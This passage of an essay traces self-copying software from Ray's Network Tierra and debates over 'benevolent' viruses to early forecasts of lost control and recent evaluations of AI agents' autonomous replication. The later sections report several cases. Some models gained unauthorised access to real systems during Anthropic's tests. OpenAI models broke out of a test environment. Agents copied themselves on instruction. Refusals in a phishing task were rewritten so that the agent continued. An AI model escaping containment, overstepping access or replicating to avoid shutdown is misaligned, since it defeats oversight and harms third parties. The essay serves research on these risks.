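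Ray's *A network experiment* (1995) records that he set up a trial network partly so that Shimomura could test its security, but that Shimomura chose not to during the workshop. The participants therefore approved the design by reasoning about it, without seeing an expert try to break it.

### What Network Tierra achieved

For the workshop trial, seven institutions offered a total of 130 machines, though Ray did not use them all. The later experiments in *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) used about 150 machines at universities and research institutes in Japan, the United States and Europe, far fewer than the thousands he had proposed. The software paused for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse.

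Ray had to force the organisms to travel. An event he called the "apocalypse" killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so any line of organisms that never moved would eventually die out.

He started with an organism made of ten "cells", which were parts of one program that ran side by side. Two cells copied the program, each doing half. The other eight each collected data from a different machine, then compared results to recommend a destination for the offspring.

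For about a year, these organisms evolved to be simpler. Blakeslee reports in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the sensory cells always disappeared. Then Joseph Hart, a programmer who worked with Ray, found bugs in the sensory code. Ray started a new run on 3 November, apparently in 1997, and this time the organisms kept more than one type of cell. In three cases, a gene (a section of the program) had duplicated, and the two copies had begun to diverge. Biologists consider this an important way for organisms to become more complex.

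In a later analysis, Ray found that the sensory cells had divided into two groups with different tasks. This raised the number of cell types from two to three, which met his target. The increase in complexity was still far short of a Cambrian explosion. In his 1998 paper, *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray acknowledged that the digital medium might never support evolution as rich as life on Earth.

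According to a retrospective account in Grow by Ginkgo, which gives no figures, the project eventually faltered because the organisms reproduced so quickly that network traffic became too expensive. If this is right, the organisms caused trouble outside the simulator without leaving it, much as the Slammer worm later disrupted services through its traffic alone. Confining the organisms to a virtual computer does not prevent this, so Ray needed his separate limits on traffic.

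None of these accounts describes an organism running outside a simulator. That would be expected if the argument is right, but Network Tierra was a weak test of it because the machines belonged to cooperating institutions and very little complexity evolved on them.

### Flaws in the simulator

The argument holds only if the simulator has no flaw that lets an organism do more than the rules allow. The Tierra simulator was an ordinary C program that accepted messages from other machines. If it had the same kind of flaw that the Morris worm exploited in finger, an oversized message could have overwritten memory outside the block reserved for organisms.

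Evolution might well have exposed such a flaw, because mutation produces many strange programs that no tester would think to try. Ray's first laptop executed 12 million Tierran instructions an hour. At that speed, 150 machines running around the clock would execute about 16 trillion a year.

An organism that triggered a flaw in the simulator would most likely have crashed it. To escape, the organism would have needed a working program for the real processor. Selection could not build such a program gradually, because an organism inside Tierra got no advantage from bytes that would almost work on a processor it never used directly. An accidental escape was therefore extremely unlikely, even if a flaw existed.

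A person could deliberately look for a flaw and write a program to exploit it, and some AI models can now do much the same. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

The reserve would also have been slow to repair. Ray did not expect to have accounts on most volunteers' machines, so the volunteers would have had to install each new version themselves, and he predicted that they would tire of it. Many owners of ordinary computers also put off installing security patches, which later helped the Slammer worm spread.

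### People who take the code out

Levy wrote that the organisms' code would not work outside the simulator. That is true if someone only copies the code, but a competent programmer could probably translate it for a real computer, since Tierran has only 32 instructions. Ray had already done the reverse with the ancestor organism, which he rewrote in Tierran from a self-copying program for a real computer.

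Translating the organisms that actually evolved would not have mattered much, because the result would have been a small program that copied itself, which many programmers could already write. A translated organism would also have lost the error-tolerant language that allowed it to evolve, so Ray's worst fear, a worm that kept changing by itself, would not necessarily have followed.

The danger would have been greater if the reserve had succeeded. Ray thought the most obvious use for its organisms was as independent agents on computer networks, because they would have evolved to navigate a network. He also suggested translating finished products into ordinary machine code. A company could then have sold programs that were good at moving between computers and no longer confined to Tierra, with neutering as the main safeguard.

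Checking that neutering had worked would have been hard. Tests could show that a program recognised patterns well, but not that it would never copy itself. Developers would have had to understand the code, and Ray found evolved code much harder to read than code written by people, especially when several parts ran at once. They could not have relied on an automatic check either, because Cohen had proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. They could have kept the original protection by leaving the product in Tierran, but it would have run more slowly.

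### Mistakes by operators

Ray's first plan depended on people keeping a computer isolated. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran security tests that depended on the same thing. The tests measured how well models could break into simulated targets, and the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But some of the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

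In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In August it found another incident, from January, with the same cause. Neither company had known about the connection until the July review, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

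Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to clarify that a misunderstanding had left the environment connected and that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped". They did not copy themselves out either. Anthropic later concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly, but still believed the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

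The same mistake would have mattered much less with Tierra. If someone had accidentally connected a computer running the original version to the internet, the organisms would have had no instruction for using the connection, and their code would have done nothing on other machines. Anthropic's models could use ordinary software on ordinary systems, so the tests relied on there being no connection, but there was one, even though the models had been told otherwise.

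The safeguard that Langton and Farmer suggested would be difficult to apply to such tests. A model confined to an invented language on an invented computer could do little harm elsewhere, but the test would show much less about its ability to break into real systems.

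## The dispute over useful viruses

While Ray kept his self-copying programs inside a simulated computer, Fred Cohen wanted such programs to do useful work on ordinary computers. He argued for this in 1991 in a magazine article, "Friendly Contagion", and a paper, "A Case for Benevolent Viruses". According to a profile by the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, he had in mind maintenance viruses that would do a system administrator's chores, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors.

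### Cohen's maintenance programs

Bontchev explains that Cohen's maintenance virus was really a worm. Before settling on a machine, a copy looked for a file with a particular name, which someone had put there as an invitation. Each copy also recorded how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism killed copies that did too little, so the population would shrink when there was little to clean up. The Morris worm had no such mechanism for removing its immortal copies.

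Dibbell reports that in one of Cohen's experiments, the programs' methods of finding unwanted files also mutated at random, and the least wasteful methods survived. Cohen had shown that "anything a Turing machine can compute, a virus can evolve". Viruses could therefore do any computation in principle, though this doesn't show that they would be a good way to do it.

Cohen also wrote two Unix programs that acted as bill collectors. His idea was that a long job could outlast any single copy of the program doing it. IT World Canada's *Viruses* compares this to memory, which seems to persist even though individual neurons die.

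Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. According to the undated article *Are There Good Viruses?*, he had not yet paid anyone, and most researchers thought an ordinary program could do anything a useful virus could do just as easily. Mark Ludwig ran a separate annual contest, which one year rewarded the smallest working DOS virus.

### Liveware asks first

Harold Thimbleby and Ian Witten subtitled a 1989 article "A Social Use of Computer Viruses". In *New Approach to Sharing Data in Social Networks* (1990), Witten, Thimbleby and two colleagues described a system called liveware. They started from the observation that people often share information informally, even in chance meetings, and that many personal computers were not networked. Their prototype was an electronic directory that spread on floppy disks as people exchanged them.

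Copies of a directory can easily become inconsistent, so each entry had an owner, and only the owner could change it. Two versions of an entry therefore differed only in age, and the newer one could safely replace the older.

Liveware announced its presence and asked the user's permission before doing anything. Spafford thought it might prove valuable, though the only examples he knew of in 1994 were those by Thimbleby and his colleagues.

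Thimbleby himself said in a 2002 lecture, *Computer Viruses*, that for any supposedly good virus there was "always a far better way" to get the same result. He also warned that vandals could copy a good virus and turn it to other uses, as had already happened with some virus-hunting programs.

### Spafford's ethical objection

Spafford called true viruses "inherently unethical and dangerous" and compared experiments on them to experiments on smallpox or anthrax. He argued that viruses run without consent, that nobody can recall them, and that even one meant to be harmless can do significant damage. He also considered releasing an experimental virus poor science, since the experiment has no controls and its subjects have not agreed to take part.

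Spafford objected to only some kinds of copying. People who use compilers and backup utilities know roughly what these programs do, give at least implied permission and can watch the copying. By these standards, Cohen's maintenance program was much better than an ordinary virus, provided its invitations were genuine.

Spafford worried that the contests might attract careless people. "Self-reproducing code is easier to write than to control," he wrote. Cohen could reply that his own design included controls, but a public prize could not ensure that contestants would use the same controls.

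### Bontchev's twelve objections

Bontchev asked members of an online virus forum why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Most concern consent, control or changes to other people's programs.

| Objection | The worry | Does it concern copying itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The author cannot decide where the virus goes | No, an invitation system could limit it |
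| Recognition | Antivirus software will raise alarms about good viruses too | Mostly no, it comes from changing other programs |
| Wasted resources | Copies use disk space, memory and processor time | Yes, though one copy per machine may cost little |
| Bugs | The author cannot correct or withdraw every copy | Partly, since copying also spreads the mistake |
| Compatibility | Some programs refuse to run after a virus changes them | No, it comes from changing other programs |
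| Effectiveness | A program that does not copy itself could do the job | Yes |
| Unauthorised changes | The virus alters people's data without permission | No, it concerns consent |
| Copyright and ownership | A software maker may refuse to support an altered program | No, it comes from changing other programs |
| Misuse | An attacker could add harmful code to a good virus | Yes, because the virus would carry that code to many machines |
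| Responsibility | Virus writers will use good viruses as an excuse | No, it concerns other people's behaviour |
| Trust | Users feel they have lost control of their computers | No, it concerns consent and control |
| Bad name | People will reject anything called a virus | No, it concerns the word |

Asking for permission does not always solve the problem of consent. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that urgently needs to run a program to keep a patient alive, but stops to ask whether a virus may infect it. Cruncher, a real virus that compressed files to save disk space, asked before installing itself in memory. Users could stop it from asking only by letting it install itself every time.

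The objection about effectiveness is the hardest to answer, because if copying adds nothing useful, there is no reason to accept even a small risk from it. Ludwig published a virus that encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy. Bontchev found that the only practical way to use it was to switch off its automatic spreading, which left an ordinary encryption program. Cohen's maintenance virus deleted temporary files, but each machine could already delete its own on a schedule, so sending copies around the network only added work. The essay *Viral Morality* adds that there is no guarantee of reliable feedback from viral programs doing network maintenance.

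A program can reach many machines faster by copying itself. Suppose a server has to update 1,023 computers and each transfer takes a minute. Updating them one at a time takes about 17 hours. If every updated computer also passes the update on, the number of machines that have it doubles every minute, and all of them have it after ten minutes. But if someone then discovers a serious fault in the update, it is already on all 1,023 computers, whereas the server alone would have sent it to only ten.

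### What an acceptable program would look like

Bontchev left open the possibility of useful self-copying programs. *The Regulation of Virus Research and the Prosecution for Unlawful Research?* (Kelman, 1997) lists Bontchev's four conditions for such a program: it has to wait for an active invitation, prove its identity with strong cryptography, leave other programs unchanged and not be called a virus.

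Cohen's invitation was a file name, which did not prove who had issued it, and an attacker could easily have altered the program. Bontchev proposed digital signatures, which show who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. A company would announce a program and sign the announcement. An administrator who wanted the program would post a signed invitation, and the nearest of several public stores would send a copy. The program would do nothing unless someone had invited it. The company could later send signed messages that would make every copy update or delete itself.

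Bontchev's best working example was a system that several antivirus companies already used. When a PC logged in to a company's network, the server checked the version of its antivirus scanner. If the version was old, the server offered to install a new one, and a user who refused could not use the network. This consent is rather limited, but Bontchev considered it fair because the company owned the network.

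This was a virus only in Cohen's broad sense. The server did not have to send the copying code, and a PC without that code cannot pass the program on, so runaway growth like the Morris worm's cannot occur among the PCs.

Kelman drew a much harsher conclusion from Bontchev's paper. He argued that if any of the detailed controls failed, a safe virus would become dangerous, so in practice no virus was safe. He compared viruses to high-alumina cement, which is sound if builders mix and cure it properly but which Britain banned in construction because builders make mistakes. He wanted to make virus writing a crime everywhere and require a licence for virus research. His argument is reasonable for programs that spread by themselves but much weaker for the antivirus updater, because a failed check there would not set off a chain of copying.

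### Sympathy for virus writers

While Bontchev was trying to separate useful programs from viruses, Dibbell's 1995 Wired article presented virus writers as people worth understanding. He portrayed Hellraiser, the New York virus writer, as a former graffiti artist who wanted to get his name around the world, and Ludwig as an independent scientist whom the antivirus industry had shut out. Dibbell thought fear of viruses could keep people from using self-copying programs to manage a huge, decentralised network.

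He saw a commercial version of the idea in Telescript, General Magic's language for "agents" that would travel over networks to buy, sell and trade information for their owners. Like the organisms in Ray's proposed network, the agents could copy themselves only under severe restrictions and ran only on machines with the right software. Bill Atkinson, one of the company's founders, did not want anyone to compare them to viruses.

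The article is good evidence that virus writers had motives besides vandalism, but it is weaker as a defence of what they did. By the time Dibbell wrote about him, Hellraiser had stopped writing viruses because he had decided it was "wrong to 'pollute' other people's systems", even with harmless ones. His reason is close to Spafford's objection, although he had no sympathy for the antivirus industry.

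Kelman quotes Bruce Sterling, another writer with countercultural sympathies, who thought viruses mainly hurt trusting individuals. Large organisations could pay security staff to deal with them, but someone working at home might never find out what had gone wrong.

### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

In January 1997 HyperActive Software reported Antibody, a virus that spread through documents made with HyperCard, the program Witten and Thimbleby had used for their directory. Antibody removed another virus, MerryXmas, and protected documents against it. But it did so without asking permission, and it could interfere with a document's own commands.

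Welchia, also called Nachi, tried something similar across the internet in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, removed Blaster, then downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Welchia left a different flaw open on Windows 2000 servers, according to a notice that Segal (2003) forwarded to other network operators in *AT&T Blocking ICMP*. Segal jokingly asked why Microsoft had not released such a program itself.

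Before attacking a computer, Welchia sent it a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there. Attard (2003), in *Increase in traffic to/from DSL subs since August?*, reported infected machines that sent more than 500,000 pings an hour, or about 139 a second. Each ping was 92 bytes, so a thousand such machines would have produced about 100 megabits of traffic a second.

Welchia's effects varied widely. Rowe (2003) reported in *Urgent* that the pings "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University in Michigan, although a power cut had added to the trouble. Replies to pings rose dramatically on Abilene, an American research network, but Pearson (2003), in a reply also titled *Urgent*, could attribute only some of the rise to Welchia. BGPexpert described huge floods in some networks and little extra traffic in others.

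The worm's scanning also crashed equipment that internet providers used for dial-up customers, as Geo. (2003) explained in *Worm side effects*. Operators could block the worm's 92-byte pings, but this broke a standard Windows tool for tracing network faults, which sent pings of the same size.

Welchia's author had apparently given it an expiry date. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines. After 1 January 2004, the worm removed itself from the rest when they restarted. Traffic then returned to normal, following more than four months of disruption.

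None of these operators counted the machines Welchia had protected, so their reports do not show whether it did more good than harm. The best argument for it is that many owners did not install patches themselves, as the Slammer worm had shown earlier that year, and a program that needed their permission would have missed them.

Consent alone would not have prevented the congestion, because Welchia would have sent just as many pings if it had still searched for machines in the same way. An active invitation from the owner, of the kind Bontchev proposed, would have provided consent and removed the need to search. But an owner who was ready to invite the program could simply download the patch from Microsoft instead.

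### What survived in software updates

In 2008, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, revived the idea of a friendly worm by proposing to spread patches from machine to machine. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008), the software would learn where to look for unpatched machines and move on once it had covered the local network. The aim was to reduce network load.

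Schneier replied in *Benevolent Worms* that good software distribution and good worms need opposite qualities. People should be able to choose whether to install a program and to remove it later, but these choices make it harder for a worm to spread. A worm spreads best if it is small and unobtrusive and keeps going without anyone's consent. He noted that Microsoft was trying to dispel the rumour that it was working on such a system.

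Schneier's argument is strong against worms like Welchia. It applies less to passing updates between computers whose owners have agreed to take part, because a computer can help deliver an update without selecting new computers to enter.

Automatic updates achieve much of what Cohen wanted. They maintain many computers without anyone visiting each one, and a new version of an updating program can even replace the old one. They also keep his idea of an invitation, because an owner or employer normally agrees to the updates in advance. They don't involve random mutation, and the copies usually don't determine where they spread next. Managed software distribution works similarly. Bontchev's example was rdist, a Unix tool that sent software to many machines and acted like a virus only when it distributed a new version of itself.

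Signatures and invitations do not protect users from a supplier that sends harmful code. Bontchev accepted this risk, which he thought no greater than the risk of Microsoft shipping a malicious program with its word processor.

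## Forecasts of software escaping human control, 1988 to 2000

The self-copying program that Bontchev considered acceptable would wait for an invitation and delete itself when its supplier sent a signed order. Between 1988 and 2000, several scientists forecast self-copying software or machines that nobody could get rid of.

A self-copying program stays beyond control only while new copies appear faster than people remove them. For about a day, the Morris worm spread faster than administrators could remove it, but its copies all ran the same instructions, so a defence that worked at one site also worked at others.

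Forecasts of lost control often treat three separate claims as one: that self-copying programs spread, that they improve, and that they acquire aims opposed to ours. Any of these can be true without the others. Slammer spread across the internet within minutes and never changed. Ray's programs became much better at copying themselves but never left a simulated computer. A program that never copies itself could still choose actions to bring about something its owner does not want.

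A spreading program that improves is harder to stop because defences against it go out of date. Suppose the number of copies of a virus grows at a rate of 0.1 a day while scanners miss it, and shrinks at the same rate once they recognise it. If the virus never changes, one update to the scanners will eventually eliminate it. If all its copies switch to a new form every 30 days, it declines only if antivirus companies respond to each switch in less than 15 days. If they take 20 days, the virus grows for 20 days and shrinks for ten, so the number of copies is multiplied by e^(0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 10), or about 2.7, in every cycle.

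A program with aims could be harder still to stop, because it could look for a way around a defence before anyone had used the defence. Natural selection can produce something similar in programs without aims, which is why Ray had worried about evolving real machine code.

### Moravec's machine descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that machines would match and then surpass human minds. According to a reader's notes on the book's biblio-excerptise page, it includes a rich discussion of viruses and artificial life. The forecast did not depend on viruses, though, since *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), his adaptation of the book, made the case without mentioning them.

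Moravec began with the retina, the part of the nervous system that researchers understood best. Its million output fibres each carry about ten results a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to calculate one result. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second. He estimated that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or ten trillion instructions a second, which was a million times the power of a desktop computer. The computing power that a dollar could buy had been rising a thousandfold every twenty years, so at that rate a personal computer would match the brain in about forty years.

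A mind needs software as well as computing power, and Moravec expected that software to come mainly from robotics, as engineers added abilities to robots in roughly the order that animals had evolved them. He predicted that once machines were as intelligent as people, they would "design their yet smarter progeny", and he welcomed the prospect of this improvement.

He saw copying as a benefit because he thought people would move their minds into computers and store copies in many places, making permanent death very unlikely. Copying would also make an unwanted program very hard to get rid of, but he did not discuss that in the essay.

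### Why Farmer and Belin thought artificial life was unavoidable

Viruses played a larger part in Farmer and Belin's forecast. They expected viruses to become more complex as computers did, and thought that someone would eventually create one "with a robust capacity to evolve". More generally, they predicted that living artificial organisms would appear within 50 to 100 years (about 2040 to 2090). These might be programs, robots or engineered cells.

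One of their reasons was that wherever a medium can hold a large amount of specific information, patterns seem to emerge that spread by taking over its resources. They based this generalisation on few examples, but the later experiments in which self-copying programs arose from random ones give it some support.

Their main reason was economic. A NASA study had examined machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, build copies of themselves and launch metal into orbit for a space station. It concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start. If each machine built one copy a year, a single machine would become 1,024 in ten years at no further cost to its owner. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), NASA did not pursue the project.

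The economic argument is weaker for software. A factory that builds factories saves its owner a lot of money, but anyone can already copy a program for almost nothing, so there is little money in a program that copies itself. Commercial pressure has been strongest for programs that can work without supervision, which are much more profitable.

Christopher Langton also considered artificial life inevitable. *Perpetual Novelty*, a Whole Earth Review report on a 1990 conference, gives this inevitability as one reason to study artificial life, with computer viruses as the example. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, Langton said the world's networks would soon be complex enough to support "a staggering diversity of autonomously evolving programs". The networks have since become far more complex, but the diversity of programs on them comes from programmers rather than autonomous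 evolution.

Farmer and Belin were most afraid of self-reproducing weapons. They took an example from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides surround their planet with armed satellites. Each side learns to jam the other's satellites, so both make their own more independent. They also make the satellites self-reproducing, because carrying material into space is hard. The satellites eventually evolve beyond anyone's control.

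Nuclear weapons remain because governments cannot agree to dismantle them. An agreement to dismantle self-reproducing weapons might come too late, because the weapons could keep multiplying after their makers wanted to stop. Farmer and Belin thought an artificial arms race could also leave behind organisms more hostile than people. This is their clearest claim about organisms with aims opposed to ours, and it assumes that artificial organisms take on their builders' purposes. They hoped that peaceful uses would lead to wiser organisms, but gave little reason to expect it.

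Nobody is known to have built such weapons. In 2020, physical machines that copied themselves still needed special surroundings, and Taylor and Dorin thought much work remained before any could evolve significantly.

The 1990 newspaper article *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* describes scientists' fear that someone developing artificial organisms on a supercomputer might accidentally release an "inextinguishable data-eating monster" into a network. Russell Brand, a computer security expert, told the newspaper that such things are very hard to control once they get out. *Is there life in your computer?*, a column about a later artificial life workshop, forecast digital microbes as intractable as AIDS and a new profession of "digital medicine" to fight them. Computer security did become a large profession, but it mostly defends against human attackers.

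### Inheriting designed changes

Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than natural ones because designers could choose useful changes and the next generation would inherit them. They illustrated this with a version of Lamarck's giraffe that realises longer necks would help its offspring and alters their genes.

They saw this as the third great acceleration in evolution, after self-reproduction and culture. In perhaps 50,000 years, culture had taken people from the first languages to the Moon, while human brains had hardly changed. Artificial organisms would be able to redesign their bodies and brains as quickly as people revise their ideas.

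Ray's 80-instruction ancestor shows how much time design can save. Each instruction could change into any of 31 others, which gives 2,480 possible single changes. If only one of them helps, random mutation will take about 2,480 attempts on average to find it. If an improvement needs two particular changes at once, there are about three million possible combinations, but a programmer who understands the code can make both changes on the first attempt.

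The advantage therefore depends on how well the designer understands the code. Farmer and Belin acknowledged this for genetic engineering. They expected that reading genes would be fairly easy but that predicting the effect of a change would be hard, because genes affect one another. A designer who misunderstands the code will make harmful changes, and the offspring will inherit those too.

Lamarckian inheritance can occur without a designer. Taylor and Dorin point out that Richard Laing demonstrated it in the 1970s, in a simple model of a machine that reproduces by inspecting itself. Because the machine copies what it finds in its own body, it can pass on changes to that body. Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from a stored description, so a change to its body alone is lost.

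Farmer and Belin expected people to design artificial organisms at first, usually for commercial reasons, and intelligent artificial organisms to take over the design later. While people make the changes, they can stop making them. People would lose this means of control once the organisms took over, however fast or slow evolution had been until then.

### Joy's warning about self-replication

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had helped create Berkeley Unix, the operating system that the Morris worm attacked. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that earlier weapons were not, because their products could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

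He thought two other features made this worse. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group could do enormous harm. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit and had no financial incentive to publicise the dangers.

Joy considered computer viruses less dangerous than the new technologies. He wrote that uncontrolled copying on a network could at worst disable a machine, a network or a service, while those technologies could do substantial damage in the physical world. Three years later, the Slammer worm disrupted flights and an emergency call centre. This showed that network failures and physical damage were not so separate, though the disruption fell far short of the extinction he feared.

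In the "grey goo" scenario, which Joy took from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, tiny machines would only have to multiply to destroy all other life. The robots he feared would also have to improve. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species" that made evolved copies of itself.

The robots could endanger people without being hostile. Joy quotes a later book in which Moravec compares people to South America's marsupials, most of which died out after more efficient mammals arrived from the north. Competing robot industries could similarly drive the price of energy and land beyond what people could afford, although Moravec thought that taxes on the robots' output might support people for a long time. Joy also quotes the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who describes people becoming so dependent on machines that they cannot switch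 them off. The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on this quotation, when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

Joy proposed "relinquishment": giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He rejected Drexler's artificial immune system for the planet because it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. He admitted that relinquishment would require inspecting commercial research on an unprecedented scale.

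Nobody gave up these fields, but Taylor and Dorin describe narrower rules that some researchers adopted. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, advised against building nanotechnological replicators that could evolve. The later Asilomar AI Principles call for strict controls on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

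### Replies to Joy

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had looked at the technologies without the society around them. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they compared him to Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger while food production would have grown only ninefold. In fact the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm, as Malthus's did by helping to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

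Their main argument was that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings, which people can change. An Australasian seaweed was spreading off France and California because it had found good conditions and no predators. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can organise against a threat. They can fight a disease by improving sanitation and tracking infections, and a computer virus by disconnecting their machines and distributing a cure over the same network that spread the virus.

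Brown and Duguid's argument is a strong reply to the fear of grey goo, since artificial replicators would at first work only in carefully controlled conditions. It is weaker for software, because people have already built an environment where programs can run and copy themselves, and can't easily do without it. Administrators who disconnected from the network during the 1988 worm also cut themselves off from repairs, and the Slammer worm spread faster than anyone could respond. But Brown and Duguid were right about most viruses on floppy disks, which IBM's measures kept below the epidemic threshold.

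Brown and Duguid also doubted that the step to a robot species was small. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since made that part of their argument out of date, but their point about the environment does not depend on it.

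*Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a point-by-point reply to Joy, argues that people can forecast new engineering fairly safely because they already know the principles, but that they cannot forecast new science, which understanding intelligence would be. This is a good objection to predicting dates for intelligent machines from computing power alone. The lack of a theory of intelligence turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed, because engineers built capable AI systems without one.

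### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: general-purpose robots in factories | About 2000 | Did not arrive by then |
| Moravec: a personal computer as powerful as a brain | About 2030 | Graphics cards passed his figure in the late 2010s |
| Joy: the breakthrough that makes molecular assemblers possible | By about 2020 | No general-purpose assembler exists |
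| Joy: intelligent robots | Possible by 2030 | Not yet due; AI has advanced further in software than in robots |
| Farmer and Belin: living artificial organisms | About 2040 to 2090 | Not yet due |

The forecasts did well on computing power but badly where they required new kinds of machine. Farmer and Belin had expected software to be harder to predict than hardware. Their date depended on "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and they thought progress could take much longer if it came through many small discoveries instead.

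The evolution they hoped for had not appeared in any artificial system by 2020, according to Taylor and Dorin, and no known virus can evolve robustly by itself.

But Farmer and Belin had also written that software could not evolve freely until it could learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in poorly defined situations. AI agents based on language models can now do much of this, although they came from training on large amounts of text, not from competition between self-copying programs. They could write programs and pursue goals from the start, without developers having to make them copy themselves, whereas viruses could spread long before they could improve without a programmer's help.

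## What an AI agent needs to copy itself without people

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, often called scaffolding, that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. To copy itself, an agent has to transfer copies of both parts to another machine and start them there. The scaffolding is small, but the model can contain billions of weights, the numbers set during training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion weights, which take up about 145 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 36 million times the size of a 4,000-byte virus. Sending them over a 100-megabit connection would take more than three hours, and an ordinary PC could not run the model.

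Researchers use the term autonomous replication for an AI agent setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. A virus usually fails in a situation its author did not foresee, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

### From forecasts to a list of abilities

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals made the old fear of self-copying software testable in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). ARC Evals, now called METR, measures dangerous abilities in AI models. The paper defines an agent as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it can do four things: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

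The definition does not require an agent to steal its own weights, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else leaked or stole them. They worried that nobody could put a limit on what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, especially if the copies spent their earnings on making more copies or training better successors.

This definition covers software that spreads and improves, but not software with aims of its own. METR connected the two in a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, which Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) quote in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. METR argued that an AI agent with harmful aims can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and shut it down. Replication would not give an agent such aims, but it could let an agent that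 already has them avoid shutdown.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, all easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password. One agent, assigned to obtain a volunteer's university login with a fraudulent email, took more than 100 actions but researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, though they would not rule it out for the next generation of models.

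When a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as a promise to plan the task and let the model continue from there. This happened ten times in the email task. The results therefore show the agents' ability to do the tasks rather than their inclination to do them.

### Weights, computing power and money

An agent built on an open-weight model can easily get the weights, because anyone can download and run them. An agent built on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers and never holds the weights. If it copied only its scaffolding, the code that calls the model, every copy would stop working when the developer cut off access, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. It would have to steal the weights before it could run independently of the developer.

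The agent also needs a machine that can run the model. It can rent one, which takes money and usually an account, or break into one, which takes hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of these skills separately with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that Black and colleagues published in 2025. In one task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

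AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it.

An agent has to complete all the stages in sequence, so its overall success rate can be much lower than its rate on separate tasks. With four stages and a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all of them only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If it could try each stage up to three times, its chance at each would rise to 94% and its overall chance to 77%. This assumes that a failed attempt does not make the next one harder, but a real bank or cloud provider might block the agent after one failure.

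RepliBench also uses simplified versions of the real tasks. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try without being told to.

### Installing a working copy

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2024) tested installation directly. They told two agents to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The agent based on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in five. Neither agent refused in any trial. Some failures showed a poor grasp of the task. The Llama agent sometimes started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its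 own model while trying to fix a conflict between programs.

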